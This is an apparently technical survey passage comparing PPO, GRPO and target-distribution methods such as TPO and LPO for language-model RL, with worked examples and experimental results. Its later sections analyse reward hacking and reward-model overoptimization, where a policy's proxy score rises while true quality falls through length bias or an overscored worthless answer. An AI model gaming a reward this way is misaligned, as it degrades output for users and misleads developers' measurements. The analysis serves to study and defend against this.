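The policy-gradient estimate can be very noisy. Suppose two responses are equally likely, have rewards of 11 and 10, and each have their own adjustable logit. Sampling the better response gives a gradient of 5.5 for its logit, while sampling the worse one gives a gradient of −5 for that same logit. The average is 0.25, which is in the right direction, but the individual gradients are about 20 times larger.

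The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. The difference $r - b$ is called the advantage. The subtraction leaves the average gradient unchanged because probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is zero. With $b = 10.5$, either sample raises the better response's score by 0.25.

### PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) usually takes its baseline from a value network, which predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response. This gives each token its own advantage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. In training on human preferences, the reward usually combines the reward model's score with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes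 for InstructGPT.

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and limits the effect of that ratio by clipping:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

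Training maximizes the average of this expression. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it, and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The loss raises that probability until it reaches 0.36 if the token's advantage is positive, or lowers it until it reaches 0.24 if the advantage is negative. If updates on other text move a token with a positive advantage below 0.24, the loss still raises its probability.

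Clipping removes the gradient on a token once its probability has moved far enough, but it does not move the probability back. If one large step raises the good token's probability to 0.45, clipping leaves it there, whereas training toward a target distribution would lower it again. Zhang, Hong and colleagues also object that clipping biases the gradient.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples $K$ responses to each prompt and compares them with each other:

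$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, and PPO's clipping still applies. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, this saves memory and makes it easier to scale up training on a learned reward model.

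GRPO's advantages equal TPO's standardized rewards. GRPO multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, while TPO exponentiates the standardized rewards to build a target distribution.

### The first step toward a target

Qu and colleagues prove that the two uses coincide at the start of an update. Let $A$ be any set of advantages that sum to zero over the group, and let $p$ be the candidate distribution computed from whole-response log-ratios. When the policy still equals the one that generated the samples,

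$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(A)\big)$$

At that moment every $p_i$ is $1/K$, so the reverse-KL gradient derived earlier reduces to $-A_i/K$ on each response.

So a group policy-gradient step is exactly a gradient step on the reverse KL toward $\mathrm{softmax}(A)$. Softmax ignores the subtracted mean, which leaves the number that divides the rewards as the only difference between the implied targets. Qu and colleagues work these out for GRPO and two of its variants, Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and MaxRL, which divides by the mean:

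| Method | Advantage | Implied target |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $r_i - \bar r$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(r)$ |
| GRPO | $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\sigma)$ |
| MaxRL | $(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\bar r)$ |

Several other methods fit the same scheme. DAPO, CISPO and GSPO have the same target as GRPO but change the clipping or how they average over tokens. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward, which is the same as multiplying Dr. GRPO's advantage by $K/(K-1)$. One version of REINFORCE++ divides the advantage by the standard deviation over the whole batch, so every prompt gets the same tilt strength.

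For a single prompt, all three advantages in the table point in the same direction and differ only in size. One small step doesn't bring the model close to any of the targets, so their sharpness affects training only by changing each prompt's weight relative to the others. The next table gives that weight for pass-or-fail rewards and eight samples, with Dr. GRPO's weight set to 1. The last row is for the first step of LPO's forward-KL version with GRPO's target.

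| | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| MaxRL | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| LPO, forward KL | 5.7 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

With pass-or-fail rewards, even the forward KL gradient is initially a policy gradient that gives more weight to hard prompts, much as MaxRL does. Its direction can also differ from that of a policy gradient when rewards are graded.

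### Where the methods part

The equality holds only before the first step. Qu and colleagues show that the mismatch then grows in proportion to how far the response probabilities have moved, and that it is larger when the advantages are large. To see what happens, suppose one of eight responses is correct and its probability rises while the wrong ones keep theirs. The three losses push on its log-probability as follows:

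| Growth in the correct response's probability | GRPO without clipping | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 (first step) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| ×2.7 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| ×7.4 | 2.44 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| ×20.6 (target reached) | 6.80 | 0 | 0 |
| ×54.6 | 18.1 | −0.10 | −0.14 |

The unclipped policy gradient multiplies a response's advantage by the importance ratio, so the gradient grows as the response's probability rises. Under both target losses, the gradient instead shrinks to zero as the probability reaches its target, then reverses if the probability overshoots. In practice, GRPO uses clipping to stop the growth, but it clips each token separately, so the probability of a long response can still change a lot.

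A KL penalty can also give a policy gradient a stopping point. If the objective subtracts $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\mathrm{old}})$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the samples, the weight on each sampled response becomes its advantage minus $\beta$ times its log-ratio, up to a baseline. Zhang, Hong and colleagues point out that this is the GVPO gradient with samples from the current policy. It vanishes at the exponential target with $\kappa = 1/\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a more extreme target.

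Other papers have made similar comparisons. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) groups several methods by their shared exponential target and separates them by whether they fit it with squared error, weighted likelihood or an importance-weighted return. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives GRPO and DPO from a single framework in which they differ only in how they normalize their baselines. A method can also get weights that sum to zero and respond to the current policy without using a target. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) obtains such weights by differentiating the probability of a partial ranking.

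The differences should therefore appear when steps are large, when training reuses samples, or when the loss is something other than the reverse KL. Qu and colleagues tested the limiting case, with exactly one update per batch, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target value. The reverse-KL version of LPO and GRPO had practically indistinguishable training curves. The forward-KL version learned faster early on and solved more puzzles when it had many attempts.

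### TPO on small problems

Kaddour began with problems small enough to compute the updates exactly. One had 100 separate multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and every method had to divide a step of fixed total length among the questions. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.1, TPO weights that question by 0.73 and GRPO by 0.33. At 0.9, the weights are 0.96 and 3.0. GRPO therefore gives the nearly solved question nine times as much of the step as the hard one, while TPO divides the step almost evenly. TPO finished with a lower error than GRPO, although GRPO improved slightly faster at the start.

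In a second test, a small network learned to classify handwritten digits from feedback on only whether each guess was right. TPO's final error was 2.9%, compared with 5.3% for a plain policy gradient and 5.9% for GRPO. GRPO was at a disadvantage because the network made only one guess per image, which left no group to compare. After a wrong guess, TPO's target moves probability away from that digit, whereas the plain policy gradient, on average, only raises the right digit's probability relative to all the others. This difference mattered most when the network was confusing the right digit with one other.

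Kaddour then trained two-layer transformers to write short sequences, such as the reverse of an input. When every correct token earned credit, all the methods could learn, and TPO's lead over GRPO depended on the vocabulary size. With 16 possible tokens, TPO reached 1% error in 102 steps and GRPO in 148. With only two, TPO needed 58 steps and GRPO 904. On four tasks that gave credit only up to the first mistake, TPO always reached 1% error and GRPO never did. DG, a recent policy-gradient variant that scales each update by how unexpected the sampled action was, also solved all four. On one of them it was nearly as fast as TPO, taking 349 steps against 321.

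### TPO when only a perfect answer earns a reward

The largest differences came from a task in which the transformer earned a reward only if every token was right. The vocabulary had two tokens, so an untrained model gets a ten-token sequence right about once in 1,024 attempts. TPO and GRPO drew eight responses to each of 100 prompts, so the first batch contained less than one correct response on average.

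Kaddour compared the methods in two ways. The first matched the number of prompts. Every method used 100 prompts per step, so PPO and DG, which draw one response per prompt, had an eighth as many responses as the others. The second matched the number of rollouts, or sampled responses, so PPO and DG used 800 prompts per step. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake.

| Matched | Tokens | TPO | GRPO | GRPO without KL penalty | PPO | DG |
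|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 7 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 12.0 | 33.8 |
| Prompts | 8 | 8.6 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 26.3 | 58.8 |
| Prompts | 9 | 6.1 | 30.0 | over 95 | 90.6 | over 95 |
| Prompts | 10 | 7.4 | 50.4 | over 95 | over 95 | over 95 |
| Rollouts | 7 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 78.1 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Rollouts | 8 | 2.8 | 23.2 | 83.8 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Rollouts | 9 | 5.3 | 36.2 | over 95 | 66.2 | over 95 |
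| Rollouts | 10 | 19.0 | 48.7 | over 95 | over 95 | over 95 |

TPO had the lowest error in every row. At ten tokens, its error was 7.4% against GRPO's 50.4% with prompts matched, and 19.0% against 48.7% with rollouts matched.

The ordering of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures. Kaddour describes the matching as changing the batch size and learning rate only for methods that draw one response per prompt, so TPO's two results at ten tokens should come from the same experiment. Yet the errors were 7.4% and 19.0%. Either some other setting changed or the results vary a lot between runs. A model that never finds a first success learns nothing, and one such failure in 20 runs adds 5 percentage points to the average error.

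The comparison also depends on GRPO's KL penalty, which had a weight of 0.04 in these runs and measured distance from the policy that generated the batch. Ignoring clipping, that weight corresponds to a target with $\kappa = 25$, whereas TPO used $\kappa = 1$. For a group with one success in eight, GRPO's target would raise the correct answer's log-probability relative to each wrong one by about 76 nats, compared with 3 nats for TPO. Kaddour reports that reducing the penalty weight from 0.04 to 0 increased GRPO's error at seven tokens from 14.5% to 66.6%. GRPO therefore depends heavily on the penalty, and a stronger one might have closed part of the gap with TPO.

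### Removing parts of TPO

Kaddour also tested variants of TPO on the same kind of task. One variant dropped the anchor, so its target was a softmax of the standardized rewards alone. Another, called Group PG, kept the same samples but used their standardized rewards as weights in an ordinary policy gradient. Group PG performed worst overall, and at ten tokens every variant had an error above 99%, compared with 7.4% for full TPO.

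Dropping the anchor does damage, probably because more than 99% of the groups contain no success early in training. With the anchor, the target for such a group equals the current distribution, so the group contributes nothing to the first update. Without it, the target gives all eight failures equal probability, and training keeps pushing the model toward randomness on almost every prompt.

Group PG's failure is harder to interpret because replacing the target with plain weights removes both the fitting step and whatever kept the policy near its starting point during repeated passes over a batch. GRPO uses similar weights with clipping and a KL penalty, and its error was 50.4%. Much of Group PG's failure may therefore come from the lack of a limit on how far the policy moves.

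In another test, GRPO's loss excluded every group whose responses all earned the same reward. This raised GRPO's error on eight-token sequences from 6.3% to 29.7%. The advantages in such groups are all zero, but the KL penalty still acts on these groups after the first pass and keeps the policy from drifting on prompts it has not solved.

### Repeated passes and group size

Kaddour varied the number of passes over each batch on the eight-token task, with 32 responses per prompt. TPO had a lower error than GRPO even with one pass, which suggests that safe reuse of samples is not the main benefit of a fixed target. GRPO's error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four, 3.3% with eight and 1.1% with 16. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% throughout, and was 0.02% with one pass and 0.05% with four.

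TPO did better than GRPO even with a single pass over each batch, when no data was reused. That part of its lead must come from the first step, where TPO differs from GRPO in using the forward KL and in weighting candidates by the policy's own probabilities. Extra passes mainly made TPO learn faster. After 400 steps, its error was 0.2% with four passes per batch and 1.1% with one. GRPO did nearly as well with 16 passes, so part of its weakness elsewhere comes from its sensitivity to the number of passes, which a developer could tune.

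TPO's error fell with each increase in group size, while GRPO's fell from 19.4% with four responses per prompt to 4.4% with 32, then rose to 5.6% with 64.

Both sweeps include a run with 32 responses and four passes, but their results differ. TPO's error, averaged over 30 seeds, was 2.6% in one sweep and 0.05% in the other. GRPO's error was 4.4% and 6.3% in the two sweeps, and it levelled off at 12.7% in an earlier set of ten runs. Differences of a few percentage points are therefore within the range seen when these experiments are repeated, but GRPO's 50.4% error at ten tokens is well outside it.

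### TPO on language models

Kaddour compared TPO with GRPO on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 responses per prompt. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, both methods answered about 85% to 87% of held-out questions correctly, but TPO reached 50% about ten steps earlier on Qwen3-1.7B.

The results were very different on graph colouring, a puzzle in which the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On the Qwen model, GRPO's score stayed near zero for 300 steps, while TPO's rose to about 0.96. Both methods learned on the DeepSeek model, where TPO reached about 0.96 and GRPO reached 0.81. The pattern was the same on Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

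A score that stays at zero often means the run was badly configured, and two details make that plausible here. Kaddour added a KL penalty to both methods for GSM8K but describes none for the puzzles, although it was GRPO's main source of stability in the small experiments. The learning rate was also 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate in the LPO experiments. TPO evidently tolerated these settings better, which is useful, but the runs do not show that GRPO would fail after ordinary tuning. The puzzle scores also come from training prompts rather than held-out ones.

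### LPO at matched temperature

Qu and colleagues designed their comparison to isolate the fitting step. For each of GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, they built a forward-KL and a reverse-KL version of LPO with the same implied target. They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, mathematics (at two model sizes), programming and geometry, which makes 15 comparisons for each version. They measured Pass@1, which is the average accuracy of a single answer, and Pass@k, which rewards variety because it is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct.

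| | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the matching policy gradient on Pass@1 | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Beat the matching policy gradient on Pass@k | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The forward version also beat the reverse version on Pass@k in 13 of 15 cases, as expected, since its loss penalizes dropping any good answer. If the two were equally good, 13 or more wins out of 15 would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the comparisons share models and data, so there are effectively fewer than 15 independent tests.

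These counts come from training curves. The final scores on six mathematics benchmarks show how large the gains were, with Pass@1 first and Pass@k second in each cell:

| Model | Implied target | Policy gradient | LPO, reverse KL | LPO, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | GRPO | 32.5 / 42.1 | 35.0 / 42.3 | 35.3 / 46.1 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 32.2 / 42.2 | 32.9 / 43.9 | 33.4 / 42.5 |
| | MaxRL | 32.4 / 42.8 | 33.6 / 45.0 | 35.0 / 45.6 |
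| 8 billion | GRPO | 47.6 / 54.5 | 48.7 / 56.5 | 50.3 / 58.3 |
| | Dr. GRPO | 49.1 / 60.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 | 49.5 / 59.4 |
| | MaxRL | 48.6 / 58.2 | 50.6 / 60.3 | 50.5 / 63.1 |

On average, the forward version gained 1.9 points on Pass@1 and 2.5 on Pass@k, and the reverse version gained 1.0 and 0.8. With Dr. GRPO's target on the larger model, the policy gradient beat the reverse version on both measures and the forward version on Pass@k. The scores have no error bars, and some benchmarks are small (the 2024 AIME has 30 problems), so a gain of one point could easily be noise.

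The reverse version's record is somewhat puzzling. Each batch received two updates, and the first is equivalent to the matching policy-gradient update, so the reverse version's advantage has to come from the second, after the policy has moved only slightly. Either small corrections accumulate over hundreds of batches, or some of the 13 wins reflect differences between runs.

From the first update onward, the forward version differs at least in giving hard prompts more weight. If this weighting explained all of the improvement, MaxRL's policy gradient, which also favours hard prompts, should do about as well as the forward version with GRPO's target. Their Pass@k scores are nearly equal on the 8-billion-parameter model, at 58.2 and 58.3, but MaxRL trails by 3.3 points on the smaller model. Prompt weighting may therefore account for some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

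Further runs mostly favoured the forward version. On a 14-billion-parameter model with 53,000 harder problems, it took 70 steps to match GRPO's best result from 200, while the reverse version only equalled GRPO on Pass@1. On Countdown, LPO's lead was largest with small groups of responses, and the lead appeared in models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama families. On general reasoning tests unrelated to the training data, the average gains over the three policy-gradient methods ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 points, with losses on some individual tests.

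Both versions also kept their outputs more varied than the policy-gradient methods did, had smaller and steadier gradients, and produced longer answers. The longer answers complicate the comparison a little, since longer reasoning may itself raise scores and takes more compute.

### The loss matters as well as the target

When Qu and colleagues replaced LPO's loss with weighted likelihood, the 1.7-billion-parameter model was far less accurate on mathematics than with either LPO or GRPO. They attribute the drop to the lack of competition between responses, which makes the updates unstable.

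The weights in GRPO and LPO sum to zero, unlike those in weighted likelihood. On fresh samples, this property seems to matter more than whether a method defines its target distribution explicitly.

Results from squared-error fitting agree with LPO's. GVPO, whose weights also sum to zero, beat GRPO on competition mathematics. Zhang, Hong and colleagues found a similar advantage when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 104 kinds of automatically scored puzzle. They grouped the results into five areas, and GVPO led in all of them, by 4 points in pattern recognition and 26 in mathematics. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GVPO averaged 27.7 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.4 for GRPO and 22.8 before training.

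### Checkable rewards and the missing comparison

All the TPO and LPO experiments use rewards that a program can compute, such as whether the final answer is correct, the share of software tests passed or a puzzle score. None uses a reward model trained on human preferences. Qu and colleagues note that their theory allows any real-valued reward and leave tests with learned reward models to future work.

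TPO's results may not carry over to reward model scores. Its largest gains appeared when most groups contained no successful response and therefore provided no signal. A reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so such groups would be rare. When rewards were plentiful, TPO's lead over GRPO was usually smaller, and the two ended up equal on GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark against DPO is not a fair test of DDO-RM. They call for a comparison with PPO in which both methods use the same reward model, prompts and number of generated responses, followed by one with GRPO on larger candidate sets, but they did not run either comparison.

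The closest evidence is REBEL's summarization test, in which REBEL and PPO used the same learned reward model. REBEL was clearly ahead only with the smaller policy. This suggests that an explicit fit can at least match PPO, but the experiment did not test a cross-entropy loss over a group of candidates. GVPO's one experiment with a learned reward model compared GVPO only with DPO.

All these results come from the people who developed the methods. The TPO and LPO results partially corroborate each other, since two separate teams trained on almost the same forward-KL loss and both found improvements over GRPO. However, the teams computed the candidate probabilities differently, and each chose the settings for its own GRPO baseline.

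## What happens when the reward model is wrong

A reward model trained on human comparisons makes mistakes, and the target distribution turns some of them into changes in the policy.

### One wrong score

Suppose the reward model scores candidate $i$ too high by $\delta$ and scores every other candidate correctly. If $q$ is the target that correct scores would give and $\hat q$ is the one the policy trains on, then

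$$\frac{\hat q_i}{\hat q_j} = \frac{q_i}{q_j}\, e^{\kappa\delta}$$

For $\kappa\delta = 2$, the error multiplies the candidate's odds by about 7.4, whether the response is good or bad.

Candidates A, B and C have probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and true rewards 1, 2 and 4, with $\kappa = 0.5$. If the reward model gives A a score of 5 instead of 1, the target changes from (0.264, 0.262, 0.474) to (0.726, 0.097, 0.176). The update then raises the average score from 3.9 to 4.5 but lowers the average true reward from 1.9 to 1.6. The average true reward starts to fall once A's error exceeds about 2.9, when C still has the highest score.

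### Four kinds of error

A constant shift, such as 5 extra points for every answer to one prompt, has no effect because the softmax cancels it.

An error in the scale of the scores has the same effect as multiplying $\kappa$. If the scores are twice as far apart as they should be, a developer who sets $\kappa = 0.5$ gets the target for $\kappa = 1$, and C's target probability is 0.753 instead of 0.474. The order of the responses is still right, so the average true reward still rises, but the policy moves further than intended. DDO-RM does not correct this error. TPO's standardization removes it, but also removes real information about the size of the gaps. Rescaling all the scores by a single factor would correct the error and keep that information. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found such a factor for each reward model by rescaling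 its scores until they best predicted the preference probabilities in a validation set. The scores were miscalibrated because the training labels recorded only which response won, not by how much. They rescaled the scores after the experiments, but a developer could do it before building any targets.

If noise changes a response's score by $\delta$, it multiplies that response's weight in the target by $e^{\kappa\delta}$, and $\delta$ differs for each response. Suppose there are many equally weighted candidates, and true quality and noise are normally distributed with variances $v$ and $n$. The tilt then raises the average score by $\kappa(v+n)$ and the average true quality by $\kappa v$. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in score is a gain in true quality. Noise of this kind makes the policy move partly toward responses that were scored too high, but it never makes average quality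 fall.

A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so errors in its scores do not average out when training reuses a stored pair. Ten exact updates with $\kappa\delta = 0.2$ multiply the odds by 7.4, the same as one update with $\kappa\delta = 2$. With fresh samples, the errors fall on different responses each time, and their effects on the network's weights partly cancel.

Standardizing the scores limits the damage from a very large error, but it also shrinks the real differences among the other responses. If the reward model overscores one of eight similar responses by 100 points, the standard deviation becomes about 33, and a true gap of 3 points between two of the others falls to 0.09. At $\kappa = 1$, the overscored response's odds still rise by a factor of about 21.

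A consistent bias is worse than noise because it favors the same kind of answer on every prompt. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points for every 100 tokens. A 400-token answer then scores 0.4 higher than an equally good 200-token answer. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the longer answer's odds relative to the shorter one rise by 22% in one exact update and by a factor of 7.4 in ten. Fresh samples don't help, since their scores have the same bias, and the network can learn to write longer answers on every prompt. If the developer standardizes the two rewards and sets $\kappa = 1$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 in a single update.

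### Using only the order of two responses

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DDO-RM is more sensitive to reward model calibration than methods that use only the order of two responses. In iterative DPO, one such method, an error of scale does not affect the labels, and other errors matter only if they reverse the order.

Suppose one response is truly better by 0.5 points and the reward model overscores the other. The table gives the label for the better response, starting from equal probabilities with $\kappa = 1$:

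| Error on the worse response | DDO-RM | Order only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0 |

With an error of 0.4, the order-only label is still correct, but DDO-RM loses most of its signal. With an error of 0.6, the order-only label is completely wrong, while DDO-RM's target is only slightly wrong. So DDO-RM's extra sensitivity hurts when the ranking is reliable but the gap sizes are not, and helps when many responses are nearly tied, at least over a few updates.

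### What centring and the KL penalty can do

Zhang and colleagues say that centring and the KL term mitigate miscalibration but do not eliminate it. They leave tests with noisy, rescaled and miscalibrated rewards to future work. Centring removes only the constant shift, so any protection has to come from the KL term.

The KL term limits how far a wrong score can move the policy in one update, but it measures only the size of the move, not whether it is an improvement. In the example with the overscored A, the harmful target is 0.14 nats from the starting distribution and the correct target is 0.205 nats from it, so any cap on the divergence that allowed the correct update would also allow the harmful one.

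The limit also starts afresh at each update. Add a fourth response, D, to the three candidates. It is worthless, with a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 6. The policy starts by giving D a probability of 0.01 and the other three the same relative probabilities as before. Exact updates with $\kappa = 0.5$ then have these effects:

| Updates | D's probability | Average score | Average true reward | KL divergence from the initial policy |
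|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1.94 | 1.88 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.061 | 2.89 | 2.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.219 | 3.98 | 2.66 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 4.85 | 1.97 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 0.881 | 5.76 | 0.47 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 6.00 | below 0.01 | 4.60 |

No single update moves the distribution by more than 0.27 nats. In the first two updates, C gains enough probability from A and B to raise the average true reward, even though D's probability also grows. After that, D takes probability from C as well. Qu and colleagues' convergence result still applies, because it guarantees the highest reward according to whatever scores the method receives. A fixed reference with $\beta = 1$ would keep the policy at the distribution reached after two updates.

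### Reward overoptimization

In reward overoptimization, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of it in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

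$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2c$ and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going through the same data four times did not. Gao and colleagues conclude that bell-shaped noise cannot fully explain the results, because it would never make the gold score fall.

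Gao and colleagues' results on KL penalties are relevant to the choice of anchor. Penalizing divergence from the initial policy worked like stopping early. It ended the movement sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. PPO's clipping, which limits movement from a recent policy much as a moving anchor does, slowed the drift and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty. They could not explain this, and they warn that their results on penalties may depend on the settings they used.

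The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model, as in DPO and related methods, which are collectively called *direct alignment*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits these methods' win rates as judged by GPT-4. Correcting the loss for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin during the first pass through the data.

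### Measurements on reweighted candidates

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent test of exponential targets in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and weighted them by the exponential of a proxy's score, which is LPO's initial target with a very large candidate set. A gold reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the training labels and the final evaluation. The proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

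For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest average gold reward across all tilt strengths. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.1% of the variation, compared with 56.4% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 98.8%, so the exact form is uncertain, but the returns to more data clearly diminish. The pattern persisted when they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

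They also prove an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model, where responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{\,b,\; \log(1 + 2\rho M)\,\}}$$

Here $b$ is the permitted KL divergence and $\rho$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $\rho M = 1{,}000$, increasing $b$ beyond 7.6 nats cannot raise the limit. Ten times as much data raises this threshold by only about 2.3 nats. A target over eight candidates that start with equal weights is never more than 2.1 nats from that starting point, so one update stays well below the threshold, but hundreds of updates may exceed it.

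These numbers are at best a rough guide to what happens in training. Aouad and colleagues reweighted stored responses without training a network to match the result, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO diverges much further from the initial model than best-of-$n$ does for the same improvement. The gold judge was also a model rather than a person.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the tilt at which average true quality peaks, which they call the hacking threshold. They argue that, as the tilt grows, average true quality either moves steadily in one direction or changes direction exactly once. This holds if true quality, as a function of the score, has at most one peak or trough. If responses alternate between good and bad as the score rises, the average can change direction several times.

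Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the threshold from responses that have both proxy and true scores. The same check would take little compute for a target distribution, because it needs no training. In the example with D, someone who knew the four true rewards could compute the average true reward at every tilt strength and find that it peaks at about 2.72 when the total tilt is 0.84. In practice, the check requires trusted judgements of a sample of responses, and new judgements as the policy changes.

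### Training against a family of reward models

Fisch and colleagues start from their squared-error form of distillation. To guard against a bad reward model, they replace the single reward model with a family of plausible ones, $r^{(1)}, \dots, r^{(k)}$, and maximize the improvement according to the least favourable member:

$$\max_\pi \min_m \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r^{(m)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r^{(m)}\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \Big\}$$

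Subtracting the reference policy's average removes constant differences between the reward models, which would otherwise decide which one counts as the least favourable.

Suppose a reference policy gives equal probability to a good answer, a padded one and a terse one, and two reward models have opposite length biases:

| | Good | Padded | Terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

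With $\beta = 0.1$, training on model 1 alone would put over 99.9% of the probability on the padded answer, and training on model 2 alone would put over 99.9% on the terse answer. Always writing the padded answer gains 1.33 points under model 1 but loses 1.67 under model 2. Always writing the good answer gains 0.33 under both. The pessimistic objective therefore gives the good answer a probability of about 0.987, although neither model gives it the highest score.

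This objective is awkward to optimize directly, so Fisch and colleagues train with a simpler loss:

$$\min_m L_{\text{distill}}\big(r^{(m)}, \pi\big) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

For each batch, the loss uses the reward model that the policy already matches best, and the KL term pulls the policy toward the reference. This loss comes from a theorem that, among the policies that are optimal for some reward model in the family, the pessimistic solution is the one closest to the reference. The theorem needs the family to include every weighted average of its members. With only the two models in the table, the pessimistic solution is optimal for their average, but training would settle near the padded or the terse answer unless $\gamma$ were large, so the loss is less cautious than the pessimistic objective.

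Fisch and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences, relabelled the data with it, and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full relabelled data. For the ensemble, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

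When the longer summary won at most half of the pairs, every method that distilled a reward model earned significantly higher oracle rewards than DPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the pairs, distilling a single reward model did best. Adding the KL term to DPO without a reward model did no better than the distillation methods, so the reward model seems to matter more than the KL term.

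The ensemble worked because its reward models had different length biases. On data biased toward short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one training run gave no improvement. Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and chose the reward models to address it, which is harder when nobody has identified the bias.

On unaltered helpfulness data, the ensemble method improved only slightly on DPO. It beat the model from before preference training in 65.8% of comparisons, versus 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, it beat DPO 49.7% to 46.9%.

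The original pessimistic objective could define a target distribution. With $p$ as the reference, maximizing the worst case over a few candidates is a small convex problem that a computer can solve exactly, so the simpler loss would be unnecessary. DDO-RM, TPO and LPO all use a single score per response.

### Other remedies

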